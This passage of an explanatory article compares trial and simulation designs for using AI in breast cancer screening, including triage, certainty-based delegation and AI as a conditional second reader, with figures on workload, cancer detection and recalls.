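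MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM that a programme can safely use AI to reduce reading. But it had no AI-alone arm, so it does not show whether the radiologists rejected correct reads or whether the AI would have done better without them. It also tested triage and on-screen help together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

In a Spanish trial, AI cleared low-risk mammograms alone, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, a radiologist in Córdoba, compared this strategy with ordinary double reading. The study covered 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

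The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer, fewer than the Dutch range allows. The extra cancers and recalls came from standard mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, neither rate changed much.

The extra recalls may have come partly from the AI's support and partly from the change in what radiologists read. After the AI removed about two-thirds of the mammograms, cancer must have been nearly three times as common among the rest. In the Swedish experiment in which half of the women had cancer, radiologists apparently noticed and flagged abnormalities more readily. Local rules also affect recalls. Córdoba's programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of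 artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, so no arbitration panel removes the extra false alarms.

Delegating the low-risk cases to the AI prevented radiologists from overriding its most confident negative reads. They could still dismiss what it flagged in the remaining third of cases. The trial compared this approach with double reading, so it cannot show how often those dismissals were wrong.

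### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Certainty, as well as a low score, can be a reason to trust an AI's read. In 2025 Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested a rule under which a commercial AI cleared or recalled a woman alone if it was certain, and two radiologists read the mammogram if it was not. The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the AI puts the chance of cancer at 50% and falls as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%.

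The team had 41,469 Dutch mammograms. They chose the threshold on half of the women and simulated the rule on the other half. Radiologists still read 61.9% of the mammograms, according to Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Detection stayed at 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls were almost unchanged, at 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9. (The article prints these rates as percentages, but the number of cancers in the study shows that they must be per 1,000.)

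The comparison was again with ordinary double reading. The AI separated cancers from healthy cases much better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). But Verboom told the outlet that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was uncertain about. This limits the benefit of delegation, because handing over a difficult case helps only if the radiologist reads it more accurately than the AI.

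The AI occasionally gave wrong reads with high confidence. It would have cleared a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist also saw nothing suspicious, but the second disagreed, and arbitration led to the woman's recall.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested nearly the reverse, combining the AI's decision with the radiologist's specifically in uncertain cases. This raised the AUC to 0.88, from 0.83 for unaided radiologists. These figures don't compare the combination with the AI alone.

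### Using the AI only when it agrees

*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) describes another design, in which the AI serves as the second reader only if it agrees with the first reader about whether to recall the woman. If it disagrees, a second person reads the mammogram and the normal procedure follows.

The researchers simulated this with 280,594 screening examinations from two countries. Up to 87% of the examinations no longer needed a second human reader. 2% went to arbitration, compared with 13% when the AI always acted as an independent second reader. Screening performance was at least as good as with two human readers on every measure.

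This design largely avoids the situation in which British panels dismissed AI-flagged cancers, but it does so by giving the AI less influence. If the first reader clears a woman and the AI flags her, she gets a second human read. If that reader also clears her, the AI's flag has no further effect, so the design cannot find a cancer that both human readers would have missed. It can still preserve a correct suspicion, because when the first reader and the AI both flag a woman for recall, no second reader can disagree and send her to arbitration.

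The simulation compared the design with human double reading and assumed that the second readers would behave as they had in the past. In practice, they would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed on every mammogram they received. A reader who distrusted the AI could use that knowledge to side with the colleague.

In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues simulated a version in which the AI replaced the second reader only when neither it nor the first reader flagged the woman for recall. At one operating point, this cut the reading workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. With the extra panel review of women whom only the AI flagged, detection was 10.4% higher than in routine screening, recalls were about the same, and the workload still fell by up to 31%, depending on how many people took part in each review.

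That combination saves work when the AI agrees and uses some of the time saved on cases where it disagrees. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed ways of using AI in screening and reached a similar conclusion about workload. They found that triage consistently halved radiologists' reading without reducing detection, while replacing the second reader with AI could simply move the work to arbitration. When only the AI flags a woman's scan, the number of cancers found through the extra work still depends on how willing the panel is to act on the AI's marks.
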